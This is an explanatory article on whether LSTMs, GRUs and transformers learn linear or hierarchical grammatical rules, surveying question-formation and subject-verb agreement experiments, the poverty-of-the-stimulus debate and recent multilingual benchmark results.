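# Linear and hierarchical generalisation in LSTMs and transformers

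## Two rules that fit the same sentences

Linear and hierarchical generalisation are two ways of extending a grammatical pattern from familiar sentences to new ones. A linear rule refers to the position of words in the string, such as "move the first auxiliary" or "agree with the most recent noun". A hierarchical rule refers to how words group into phrases and clauses, such as "move the main clause's auxiliary" or "agree with the subject". English follows the hierarchical rules, but many English sentences also fit the linear ones. Researchers use this overlap to study how neural networks generalise. They train a network only on sentences that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the rules give different answers.

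Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, introduce the problem with the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes the question "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" The statement contains two auxiliaries (helping verbs such as "does", "can" or "will"), and forming the question means moving one of them to the front. The correct one, "does", is both the first auxiliary in the sentence and the auxiliary of the main clause. The other, "do", belongs to the relative clause "that do wait", which describes the dogs. A learner who sees only sentences like this cannot tell whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary.

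The two rules produce different questions from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The relative clause describes the subject, so its auxiliary comes before the main clause's auxiliary. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical. Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, call the rules MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN. Their sentences use "does move" where a speaker would normally say "moves", so that the task is only to choose which auxiliary to move.

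Their other task uses subject-verb agreement. The network has to change a past-tense sentence into the present tense. English past-tense verbs look the same in the singular and the plural, so the network has to infer the new verb's number from the rest of the sentence. "My zebra by the yak swam" becomes "my zebra by the yak swims" whether the verb agrees with its subject (AGREE-SUBJECT) or with the closest noun before it (AGREE-RECENT). If "yak" is changed to "yaks", the rules give different results. AGREE-SUBJECT gives "my zebra by the yaks swims", while AGREE-RECENT gives "my zebra by the yaks swim". Here "yaks" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb whose number differs from the subject's.

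### What a syntax tree records

Some groups of words behave as units. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, give the example of "three parties from Brooklyn", which can stand before "arrive" just as the single word "they" can, while "from" alone cannot. Linguists call such a unit a constituent, and a constituent built around a noun a noun phrase. Constituents sit inside other constituents, and a syntax tree is a diagram of that nesting, with the whole sentence at the top and the words at the bottom. Brackets carry the same information:

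```
(my walrus) (does move (the dogs (that do wait)))
(my walrus (who doesn't sing)) (does move)
(my zebra (by the yaks)) (swims)
```

In both walrus sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is inside one pair of brackets, wherever it comes in the word order. "Zebra" is also inside one pair, while "yaks" is inside two. The hierarchical rules need this information about depth and grouping, but the linear rules can be applied without the brackets, by counting from the left or looking back from the verb.

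The top line is a right-branching sentence, with its modifying clause at the end. The middle line has a centre-embedded clause, "who doesn't sing", which interrupts the main clause. The two question rules produce different questions only for the centre-embedded kind.

### How networks process a sentence

A neural network computes with numbers, so each word first becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The network combines these vectors with other numbers called weights. Linzen and Baroni (2020) explain in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly with each example to bring the network's output closer to the right answer.

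A recurrent network takes the words one at a time. After each word it updates a vector called the hidden state, which carries forward what the network has kept of the sentence so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write the update as

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of the current word, $h_{t-1}$ the hidden state after the previous word, $U$ and $W$ are weights and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. To arrive at "swims" after "my zebra by the yaks", the network needs the singular of "zebra" to survive three more updates, the last of them from a plural noun.

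A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with better means of holding on to things. It keeps a second vector, the context or cell state $c_t$, and controls it with gates, which are learned filters with values between 0 and 1:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ erases parts of the old context, and the add gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new material $g_t$ enters. A third gate controls what passes from the context into the hidden state. An LSTM could in principle store "singular subject" in one entry and keep it unchanged until the verb, but whether it does so depends on what it learns. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is similar and also has gates, but it has only one vector.

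A network with attention computes a weighted average of the vectors at many positions, weighting each by its relevance to the current step, so it doesn't have to rely on what the latest hidden state has retained. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, drops recurrence and uses attention alone to carry information between words. It can therefore access "zebra" as directly as "yaks" at the verb. But a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its items, so a standard transformer also adds information about each word's position to its vector, which means it can also learn linear rules.

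Either kind of network can serve as a sequence-to-sequence model, which turns a statement into a question, or as a language model, which estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. Neither the recurrent update nor attention refers to phrases or clauses.

### Ambiguous training, decisive testing

McCoy, Frank and Linzen generated their sentences from a small artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each input tells the network whether to copy the sentence or turn it into a question. The experiment depends on which combinations the training data leave out:

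| Sentence type | Example | Copying | Forming a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | the newts do see my yak by the zebra | training | training |
| Relative clause on the object | the newts do see my yak who does fly | training | training |
| Relative clause on the subject | the newts who don't fly do see my yak | training | generalisation set only |

The network therefore practises copying centre-embedded sentences, so a wrong question cannot be explained simply by an unfamiliar sentence type. Examples of turning such sentences into questions are held out of training and form the generalisation set. Ahuja and colleagues use 100,000 training examples for this task, half of them copying, and 10,000 for the generalisation set. They also keep 1,000 examples of the same kinds as the training data for an ordinary test. The ordinary test is considered first, because a network that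 fails it has not learned the task, and its behaviour on the generalisation set then means little.

The training data are ambiguous only in the sense that no question in them fits one rule but not the other. They do contain some indirect evidence from other constructions. McCoy and colleagues point out that in "my walrus by the yaks does read", the form of "does" depends on "walrus" and not on "yaks", and that the network is trained to copy sentences like this.

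Most networks cut sentences short or swapped similar words even when they moved a sensible auxiliary, so McCoy and colleagues score only the first word of each question instead of the whole question. First-word accuracy can distinguish the rules only when the two auxiliaries differ, so they drop sentences in which both are the same. They also drop sentences in which one auxiliary is singular and the other plural, because a network could get those right by matching the auxiliary to the subject's number. The corresponding measure for the tense task is main-verb accuracy, the share of outputs in which the main verb is correct, including its agreement with the subject.

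A score of 100% on the generalisation set means the network follows the hierarchical rule, and a score of 0% means it follows the linear rule. A network that chose between the two auxiliaries at random would score near 50%, so one that scores 0% must be following a rule that picks the wrong auxiliary every time. This interpretation holds only if the wrong answers are the ones the linear rule would give. McCoy and colleagues checked this and found that, for most of their networks, more than 98% of the first words produced were one of the two auxiliaries in the sentence.

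Scores around 50% are harder to interpret. The network may be guessing, or it may apply one rule to some sentences and the other rule to the rest. An average over several training runs can also be around 50% because some runs score near 0% and others near 100%. Distinguishing these cases requires results for individual runs and sentences.

Another version of the test uses minimal pairs, so the model doesn't have to produce a sentence. A minimal pair is a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible, such as "My zebra by the yaks swims" and "My zebra by the yaks swim". A language model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tests questions with pairs like "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" and "Did the man who the boy see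 will leave?"

None of these readings applies to a benchmark that mixes sentences with and without attractors. Suppose one agreement sentence in ten has an attractor. A network that follows the linear rule, always agreeing with the nearest noun, gets the other nine right and scores 90%, which looks like near-mastery of syntax. If half the sentences have attractors, the same network scores 50%, no better than guessing. In ordinary English text the subject is usually the nearest noun before the verb, so Linzen and Baroni treat even an overall accuracy above 99% as uninformative without a separate score for sentences with attractors.

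### Inductive bias

Any finite set of examples fits more than one generalisation. McCoy and colleagues borrow an example from research on word learning, in which two learners hear that a blue triangle is a "blick". One takes "blick" to mean a triangle, the other takes it to mean a blue object, and both are consistent with what they were told. Inductive bias is whatever in a learner, apart from the data, makes it favour one generalisation over another that fits equally well. In a network, it could come from the architecture, the training objective, the size of the hidden state, the learning rate, or even the seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

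A bias in this sense is a tendency that evidence can override. When McCoy and colleagues trained a sequential network and a tree-structured one on data that fit only one of the two rules, both networks learned whichever rule fit.

This is also why the ambiguity of the training data matters. A language model trained on ordinary text has probably been exposed to many sentences in which a verb agrees with its subject across an attractor. If it handles new attractors well, it has learned something about structure, but it may have learned this directly from those sentences. After ambiguous training, success must come from the learner's bias or from the indirect evidence that remains in the data.

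### The argument about children

The question example is much older than the networks. The linguist Noam Chomsky noted in 1965 that English question formation depends on structure. In 1971 he argued more fully that this reveals something inborn, and in 1980 he introduced the phrase "argument from poverty of the stimulus" for reasoning of this kind. The puzzle is that children settle on the structural rule (the three- to five-year-olds from whom Crain and Nakayama (1987) elicited questions gave early experimental support) although they supposedly hear almost nothing that would rule out the linear one. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, complained that nobody had stated the argument properly, and supplied a version with premises:

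1. Infants learn their first language either from data alone, using the general methods by which they learn other things, or with the help of inborn knowledge specific to language.
2. A learner working from data alone can never learn anything for which it lacks crucial evidence.
3. Infants do learn things for which they lack crucial evidence.
4. Therefore infants do not learn their first language from data alone.
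5. Therefore they learn it with the help of inborn knowledge specific to language.

The argument is valid. Pullum and Scholz grant premise 1 only for the sake of discussion, and premise 2 is true by definition, so the dispute is about premise 3. For questions, the crucial evidence would be sentences such as Chomsky's "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", in which the opening "is" was not the first auxiliary in the corresponding statement. Chomsky held that a person might go through life without hearing such a sentence. Pullum and Scholz object that he offered no evidence for this.

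If a learner can work out the rule for questions from agreement or other constructions, a child who never hears the deciding questions does not lack crucial evidence. Lasnik and Uriagereka (2002), however, argue in *On the poverty of the challenge* that even hearing such questions would not establish the structural rule, because a suitably adjusted linear rule would fit them too. For instance, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" is compatible with "move the first auxiliary that does not directly follow *who*".

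Yang and colleagues restate the argument in terms of a learner facing a set of hypotheses $H = \{h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_n\}$, of which $h_0$ is correct. The input is too limited and noisy to eliminate most of the rivals, yet learners reliably arrive at $h_0$. The conclusion is that learners must have biases specific to language, since it is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this. A network without built-in syntax that arrived at $h_0$ from comparable input would be an example of such a procedure, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

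Even if a network learns the hierarchical rule, it does not follow that children learn the same way. A network that learns the linear rule is even weaker evidence about children, since they may have general biases that the network lacks. McCoy and colleagues suggest, for example, that children may be more inclined than the network to apply what they learn about one construction to another. They add that children may in fact hear questions that distinguish the two rules, and that children can certainly learn from intonation and the world around them. Most neural language models also train on billions of words, while Yang and colleagues estimate that a child is exposed to fewer than 100 million by age five.

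*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski, Yankama and Chomsky, 2011) raises a more basic objection, that the thing to explain is which meanings a string of words can have. English speakers know without instruction that "Can eagles that fly eat?" asks whether eagles that fly are able to eat, and not whether eagles that are able to fly do eat, though that would also be a sensible question. First-word accuracy and minimal pairs measure which strings a network produces or assigns high probability to, so a network could do well on both without linking "can" to "eat" as a speaker does.

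## Agreement tests on models trained on ordinary text

One way to look for the hierarchical rule is to train a network on ordinary text and check which verb forms it prefers when an attractor stands before the verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) established this approach in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They collected about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia, gave an LSTM the words before the verb, and had it predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, a task they call number prediction. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the answer is plural. The network had only 50 hidden units and trained on 9% of the sentences. Linzen and his co-authors kept 90% for testing to get enough examples of rare constructions.

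The LSTM was wrong in 0.83% of cases over the whole test set, but most Wikipedia sentences are an easy test because the nouns alone are enough to predict the answer. A second network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, without verbs or function words such as "of" and "that", was still wrong in only 4.2% of cases.

Sentences with attractors are harder. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, the LSTM's error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. A network that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get all of these sentences wrong, and the nouns-only network got 46.4% of them wrong. Errors rose slowly with each additional attractor ("The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two). With four attractors, the LSTM's error rate was 17.6%, while the nouns-only network's was up to 84%, far worse than guessing.

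The LSTM seems to have relied heavily on function words to find the sentence structure. Its error rate was 3.2% with a single attractor and no relative clause. The rate rose to 9.9% with a relative clause introduced by a word such as "that", and to 25% with a relative clause that had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

### Number prediction and language modelling

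In number prediction the network receives the correct number of the verb as its training signal. Nothing in ordinary text singles out agreement in this way, so Linzen and colleagues also trained LSTMs on less direct tasks:

| Training task | What the network learns from | Errors on all test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | the words before the verb, and the verb's number | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | the same, plus the verb itself in its singular form | 0.8% |
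| Grammaticality judgement | whole sentences, half with the wrong verb form, each labelled right or wrong | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | plain text, each word predicted from those before it | 6.78% |

The language model's answer counted as correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The gap between the two models was much wider on sentences with attractors. With one attractor, the number-prediction network was wrong about 4% of the time and the language model about 33%. On the hardest sentences the language model did worse than chance, so the attractors were pushing it towards the wrong form.

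The model's small size did not seem to explain its errors. A language model from Google, with more than 300 times as many hidden units and a billion words of training text, still had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with one attractor. Linzen and his co-authors concluded that language modelling alone does not teach an LSTM this kind of dependency.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units on Wikipedia text and tested it on the same attractor sentences. It came close to the network that Linzen's group had trained directly on verb number, and it greatly outperformed that group's language models. Gulordava and her colleagues credit careful tuning of the architecture and training settings, but they did not work out which difference mattered.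 Their result shows that the 2016 failure was not due to a limit of the training objective. Nor was it simply due to size, since the Google model was much larger than theirs.

### Sentences without meaning

A network might also choose the right verb because it has learned which nouns and verbs often occur together. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it can pick "bark" because the word often occurs with "dogs", without identifying the subject. To remove this cue, Gulordava and colleagues replaced every content word in their test sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentence is grammatical but meaningless, and the network still has to prefer "finds" to "find".

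They tested four languages, using sentences with at least three words between the two agreeing words. For comparison, they used a 5-gram model, which relies on counts of sequences of up to five words.

| Accuracy | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, meaningless sentences | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
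| 5-gram model, original | 63.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| 5-gram model, meaningless | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |

The LSTM scored 7 to 14 percentage points lower on the meaningless sentences than on the originals, so word pairings helped it but cannot explain most of its success. Italian speakers who did the same task scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the meaningless ones, only 2 to 3 points above the LSTM on both.

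These figures are limited evidence because the English result rests on 41 original sentences and two constructions, and not all of the long-distance sentences contain attractors. An LSTM given only five words at a time still scored 78.0% on the meaningless Italian sentences and 85.7% on the Russian ones. Much of the test therefore does not require a long memory. When Gulordava and her co-authors sorted the Italian sentences by number of attractors, accuracy fell with each additional attractor for both the LSTM and people.

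### The first noun of the sentence

Attractors rule out agreement with the nearest noun, and meaningless sentences rule out reliance on familiar word pairings, but neither rules out agreement with the first noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the first noun is the subject, so a network that carried that noun's number forward to the verb would produce the correct form. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, trace this concern to two 2018 papers, one by Kuncoro and colleagues and one by Linzen and Leonard.

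Testing whether a model relies on the first noun requires sentences where the verb's subject is a later noun. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) includes such sentences among about 350,000 minimal pairs generated from templates. One is "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where "smiles" has to agree with "officer". An LSTM with the same architecture as Gulordava's, trained on the same 90-million-word corpus, gave the correct version a higher probability in 99% of pairs of this kind, so it was not relying on the first noun.

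But "officer" is also the nearest noun, so this sentence alone cannot rule out the nearest-noun rule. The linear rules fail on different sentences:

| Sentence | Agree with first noun | Agree with nearest noun | Agree with subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the parents ... | smiles | smile (wrong) | smiles |
| The bankers knew the officer ... | smile (wrong) | smiles | smiles |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets ... | hold (wrong) | hold (wrong) | holds |

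A network has to pass at least the first two kinds before agreement with the subject becomes a good explanation, and Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did not. They also asked people online to choose the more acceptable sentence of each pair:

| Where the verb stands | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after its subject ("The author laughs") | 94% | 96% |
| In a clause after "knew" or a similar verb | 99% | 93% |
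| Inside a relative clause ("The farmer that the parents *love* swims") | 84% | 78% |
| After a phrase such as "near the parents" | 57% | 85% |
| After a relative clause such as "that love the skater" | 56% | 88% |
| After a relative clause such as "that the parents love" | 50% | 85% |

On average, the LSTM did well where the subject was close to the verb and little better than guessing where other words came between them. On sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", with a plural subject and a singular attractor, it was right only 18% of the time, compared with 83% when both nouns were singular. Attraction could explain that difference, but the LSTM also scored only 50% when both nouns were plural and there was no singular noun to cause it. Marvin and Linzen suggest that the network preferred singular verbs by default.

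The result is hard to reconcile with Gulordava's. Marvin and Linzen explain the difference by saying that their sentences are harder than those in Gulordava's set. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Lakretz and colleagues later tested Gulordava's own LSTM on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy" and found that it preferred the correct verb form 87% of the time, and 92% with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of complete sentences, whereas Lakretz's group compared only the two verb forms. The verbs were also different, which can greatly affect accuracy. Even in sentences as simple as "The author laughs", Marvin and Linzen's LSTM scored 100% with "is" and "are" but 60% with "swims".

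### Common and rare verbs

A network that knew the rule and the number of every word would do equally well on all verbs. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) points out that template tests usually miss differences in accuracy between verbs, because researchers choose a small set of verbs by hand for each construction. The paper proposes two scores instead. One weights all verbs equally, and the other measures how likely the model is to produce a correctly inflected verb when no particular verb is specified. A model can do well on the second and badly on the first if its mistakes fall on verbs it would rarely produce.

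Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, traced the effect of verb frequency back to the training data. They studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides, and trained their own copies on Wikipedia so they could count exactly what each copy had been trained on. BERT's error rate was 3.2% on natural sentences and 16.8% on meaningless ones.

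Their counts also allow a more precise test of the pairing explanation. Some of the meaningless test sentences combined a subject and a verb that had never appeared in the same training sentence. BERT's error rate was 17.6% on these sentences and 15.6% on those with pairs it had seen. A method that only looked up how often each pair occurred would have to guess on the unseen pairs. The gap was wider in natural sentences, at 8.8% for unseen pairs against 3.3% for seen ones, so familiarity still helped.

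The relative frequency of the two verb forms mattered much more. "Combat", for example, is 102 times as common in the training text as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. In meaningless sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5%, which is worse than guessing.

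Common words differ from rare ones in many ways, so Wei's group ran an experiment to isolate the effect of frequency. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training text, then put back a set number. When they kept singular and plural forms balanced and varied the total from one of each to 10,000, errors fell steadily as the verbs became more common. When they held the number of correct forms constant and added examples of the wrong one, errors rose.

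Wei and colleagues then trained small classifiers to read a word's number from BERT's internal vectors. For rare verbs, the classifier often failed too. BERT apparently had not learned whether the form was singular or plural, so its mistakes on these verbs do not show that it lacked the agreement rule. For unbalanced verbs, the classifier did as well as before, yet BERT still chose the common form. They leave open whether BERT had the rule but a strong preference for the common form overrode it, or whether it had no rule for those verbs.

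An agreement error in a sentence with an attractor may therefore come from the attractor or from the wrong verb form being more common.

### Number units inside an LSTM

The studies described so far infer a rule from a network's output, but Lakretz and colleagues looked for the mechanism itself inside Gulordava's English LSTM. They fixed the activation of each of its 1,300 units at zero, one unit at a time, and repeated the agreement tests after each change.

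Only two units had a large and consistent effect when an attractor was present. Removing the first, which handles plural subjects, reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" from 92.0% to 48.0%. Removing the second, which handles singular subjects, reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy" from 87.2% to 54.2%. Accuracy on simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy" did not fall when either unit was removed.

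When the network reads a singular subject, the add gate of the singular unit opens and writes the number into the cell state. The add gate then nearly closes, so that "cars" cannot overwrite the value, while the forget gate stays close to 1 and preserves it. At the verb, the stored value raises the probability of the singular form. Another unit tracks the stretch from subject to verb and has strong connections to the number units, which suggests that structural information helps control them.

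The same network also contains units that store only the number of the last noun. These units are enough when the verb is close to its subject, but an attractor overwrites the number they store. The LSTM combines something like the nearest-noun rule with a separate mechanism for longer distances, and its accuracy on a given sentence depends on which of the two determines the verb's number.

So few units should not be able to store two subjects at once. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the network has to store "keys" until it reaches "are", and in the meantime it has to store "man" until it reaches "holds". If the long-distance units are already storing "keys", no other units can reliably store "man". Without "near the cabinet", "man" is next to "holds", and the short-range units can handle the agreement.

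Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian. They first checked that the mechanism was common to LSTMs with different random starting weights. In each of 20 such networks, switching off fewer than four units brought accuracy on plural subjects with singular attractors down to chance. As predicted, the model was accurate on the outer verb of nested sentences but fell below chance on the inner one. Italian speakers stayed above chance, but they also made more mistakes on the inner verb, even though it is closer to its subject.

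### Nested sentences and unequal instructions

Attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier noun, so it does not have to store them in a limited cell state as an LSTM does. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this helps, using four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When the inner subject came directly before its verb, error rates on that verb were close to zero. When three words such as "near the cabinets" were added between the subject and verb, all four models fell below chance in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they gave "hold" a higher probability than "holds". A later version of the study, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like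 Humans?*, extends the test to eight transformers.

Both linear rules predict this mistake, since the first noun and the nearest noun are both plural. But they also predict failure when a plural inner subject stands between two singular nouns, and the transformers stayed above chance in that case. A preference for plural verbs probably contributed to this difference. Lakretz and colleagues found more errors on singular subjects in every model, and in English the plural form of a verb is also its infinitive, which makes it more common.

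Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, objected to the comparison with humans. The Italian participants had done 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer. They also knew they were in an experiment and were supposed to answer correctly. The language models received only the beginning of a sentence. Their training text includes plenty of careless writing, so a continuation with a grammatical error is not necessarily a bad prediction.

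Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Without example sentences, Chinchilla also did worse than chance in two conditions. Lampinen then put a few correct sentences with different nouns and verbs before each test item. With two short examples, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", Chinchilla made fewer errors than the human participants in every condition. With eight, its error rate was below 10% in every condition. A version one tenth the size also did better than the human participants. Adding another level of nesting increased errors considerably, but Chinchilla still made fewer than people had made on sentences without the extra level.

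The short examples contain no phrase like "near the cabinets", so Chinchilla must already have been able to skip over one before it was given them. The original finding still holds for these models without a prompt, when they give the wrong verb a higher probability. But Lampinen's experiment undermines the inference that they are unable to favour the right one, and with it the contrast with humans. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that participants seemed to be near chance on their first encounters with the hardest sentences, even after practice. The comparison is still not exact, since people were tested in Italian and the models in English, and people could respond at any point up to the end of the sentence.

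### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Large models have since become so accurate on ordinary English agreement that the test hardly separates them. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, built more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages from collections of sentences that linguists had annotated for grammar. A program replaces a verb or participle with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender. They evaluated 42 language models, with these results for the largest base models of three families:

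| Model | English | All 101 languages | Least common 60% of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 99.0% | 90.2% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 98.6% | 90.2% | 78.3% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 99.5% | 82.7% | 74.4% |

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, tended to become less accurate after further training as chat assistants. Gemma 3's accuracy on English dropped from 98.6% to 96.0%.

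The English averages combine sentences with and without attractors, so they could hide errors on sentences with attractors. If only one pair in ten had an attractor, a model could average 90% while getting all of those pairs wrong, but OLMo 2, at 99.5%, would still get at least 95% of them right. Jumelet and colleagues measured how much more probability each model assigned to the correct sentence than to the incorrect one. In both Llama 3 and Gemma 3, an attractor reduced this margin, while an intervening noun of the same number as the subject increased it. Distance between subject and verb did not reduce the margin.

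This benchmark is also "fairly simple", according to *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of multilingual training, which notes that models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% on European languages. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on an artificial set of attractor sentences because they consider the natural ones too few and too dependent on word frequency and familiar combinations.

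In ordinary English sentences, large models now make very few attraction errors, although an attractor still makes their predictions less certain. Mistakes remain common in languages with little training text, but many of these mistakes are unrelated to attractors. The clearest failures in English are on nested sentences without a prompt, and that evidence comes from GPT-2 and Chinchilla, which are several generations old.

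### Deciding examples in the training text

These scores don't show how a network would have generalised from ambiguous training data, because ordinary text includes attractor sentences, which are direct evidence against the nearest-noun rule. Though rare, these sentences are still numerous in a large corpus. Gulordava and colleagues estimate that the long-distance constructions they tested occur in 0.8% of Hebrew sentences, the highest rate among their four languages. At 25 words per sentence, their 80 million words of training text would include about 25,000 such constructions, some with attractors.

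Networks also appear to learn from these examples. When Linzen and colleagues trained their number-prediction network only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb, its error rate on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, even though it had far fewer training sentences.

Gulordava's group concluded only that the text contains enough information for a network without built-in syntax to learn something about structure, which is a claim about the text as much as the network. Petty and Frank (2021) make the same point as a criticism in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, arguing that such scores cannot separate a network's bias from patterns in its training text. A network that at first favoured the nearest noun, and dropped that rule after thousands of counterexamples, could reach the same 99% as one that favoured the subject from the start.

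## Networks trained from scratch on ambiguous sentence pairs

Researchers can separate a network's bias from the evidence in its training text by writing the text themselves and leaving out every sentence that fits only one of the two rules. Frank and Mathis (2007) did this for English questions in *Transformational Networks*, and later studies reused most of their set-up.

In 2001, Lewis and Elman trained a network only to predict the next word of a question. Frank and Mathis objected that a network can do this without learning how a question relates to its statement. Other researchers had found that counts of two-word sequences were enough to pick out "Is the bird that is singing lonely?" over "Is the bird that singing is lonely?", but not when the test covered more kinds of sentence. So Frank and Mathis trained a simple recurrent network (SRN), the basic recurrent design without gates,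 to produce the question. Its input was a statement followed by a cue to copy it or turn it into a question. The 100,000 training examples included no questions with a relative clause on the subject.

The network never produced one of these withheld questions correctly, even when Frank and Mathis did not count confusions between words of the same class as errors. It usually produced a type of question it had been trained on, with some of the input's words or the same length as the input. These outputs fit neither rule, so Frank and Mathis looked at the first word alone. On average the network gave the correct auxiliary a probability of 0.45, but this fell to almost zero whenever that auxiliary was "can". Both rules treat all auxiliaries alike, so the network had not cleanly learned either one.

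McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, repeated the experiment with 100 networks of each of six designs: SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs, each with and without attention. Only the GRU with attention clearly preferred the main clause's auxiliary. They took this as a sign that a learner may not need an inborn restriction to hierarchical rules. They also compared a version of the language whose auxiliaries agree with the subject ("do", "does") with one whose auxiliaries don't ("can", "will"). All six designs chose the main clause's auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries agreed, so the indirect evidence from agreement had some effect.

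The GRU with attention did much worse on complete questions. In only 3% did it put the main clause's auxiliary at the front and delete it from its original position. In 21%, it put the right auxiliary at the front but deleted nothing, as in "could his newt who can giggle could swim", a mistake children also make. In another 24%, it put the right auxiliary at the front but deleted the wrong one, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim", an error Crain and Nakayama never observed in children. First-word accuracy counts all three kinds of output as successes, so a high score means only that a network puts the right auxiliary at the front, which is half of the hierarchical rule.

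### Nine recurrent networks

In their 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues kept the mix of copying and question formation and the 75-word grammar described earlier, but tested more network designs. In each network, an encoder read the statement word by word, and a decoder wrote the output word by word, starting from the encoder's final hidden state. In networks without attention, that vector of 256 numbers was all the decoder received from the encoder.

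With attention, the decoder also receives a weighted sum of the encoder's hidden states from every word. McCoy and colleagues compared two ways of setting the weights. In location-based attention, the weights depend only on the decoder's state and previous output, so the decoder selects a position regardless of its content. In content-based attention, they also depend on the encoder state at each position. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks with different seeds for each of the nine combinations of three recurrent units and three attention settings (none, location-based and content-based).

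They tested each network on held-out examples of the kinds seen in training after every 1,000 batches of five examples. Training stopped once a network had seen at least 30,000 batches and had not improved for three checks in a row. Each network therefore processed at least 150,000 examples, one and a half times the size of the training set.

The table gives medians over the 100 seeds. The ordinary test requires the whole output to be correct.

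| Unit | Attention | Questions, ordinary test | Questions, first-word accuracy | Tense, main-verb accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | none | 0% | not usable | not usable |
| SRN | location-based | 93% | 43% | 0% |
| SRN | content-based | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| GRU | none | 88% | 1% | 4% |
| GRU | location-based | 77% | 78% | 0% |
| GRU | content-based | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM | none | 94% | 2% | 4% |
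| LSTM | location-based | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM | content-based | 100% | 1% | 0% |

The SRN without attention confused words of the same part of speech and failed the ordinary test on both tasks, so its choice of auxiliary can't be interpreted. All three LSTMs moved the first auxiliary almost every time. The GRU's score ranged from 1% to 78% depending only on its attention. The effect of attention also varied by architecture, since switching from location-based to content-based attention raised the SRN's score and sharply lowered the GRU's.

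The SRN with location-based attention began 45% of its questions with the first auxiliary and 43% with the main clause's auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues class it as preferring the linear rule, but these figures are closer to no preference. None of the nine designs got more than a few complete questions right on the generalisation set, not even the two that usually chose the right first word.

### Why one task is not enough

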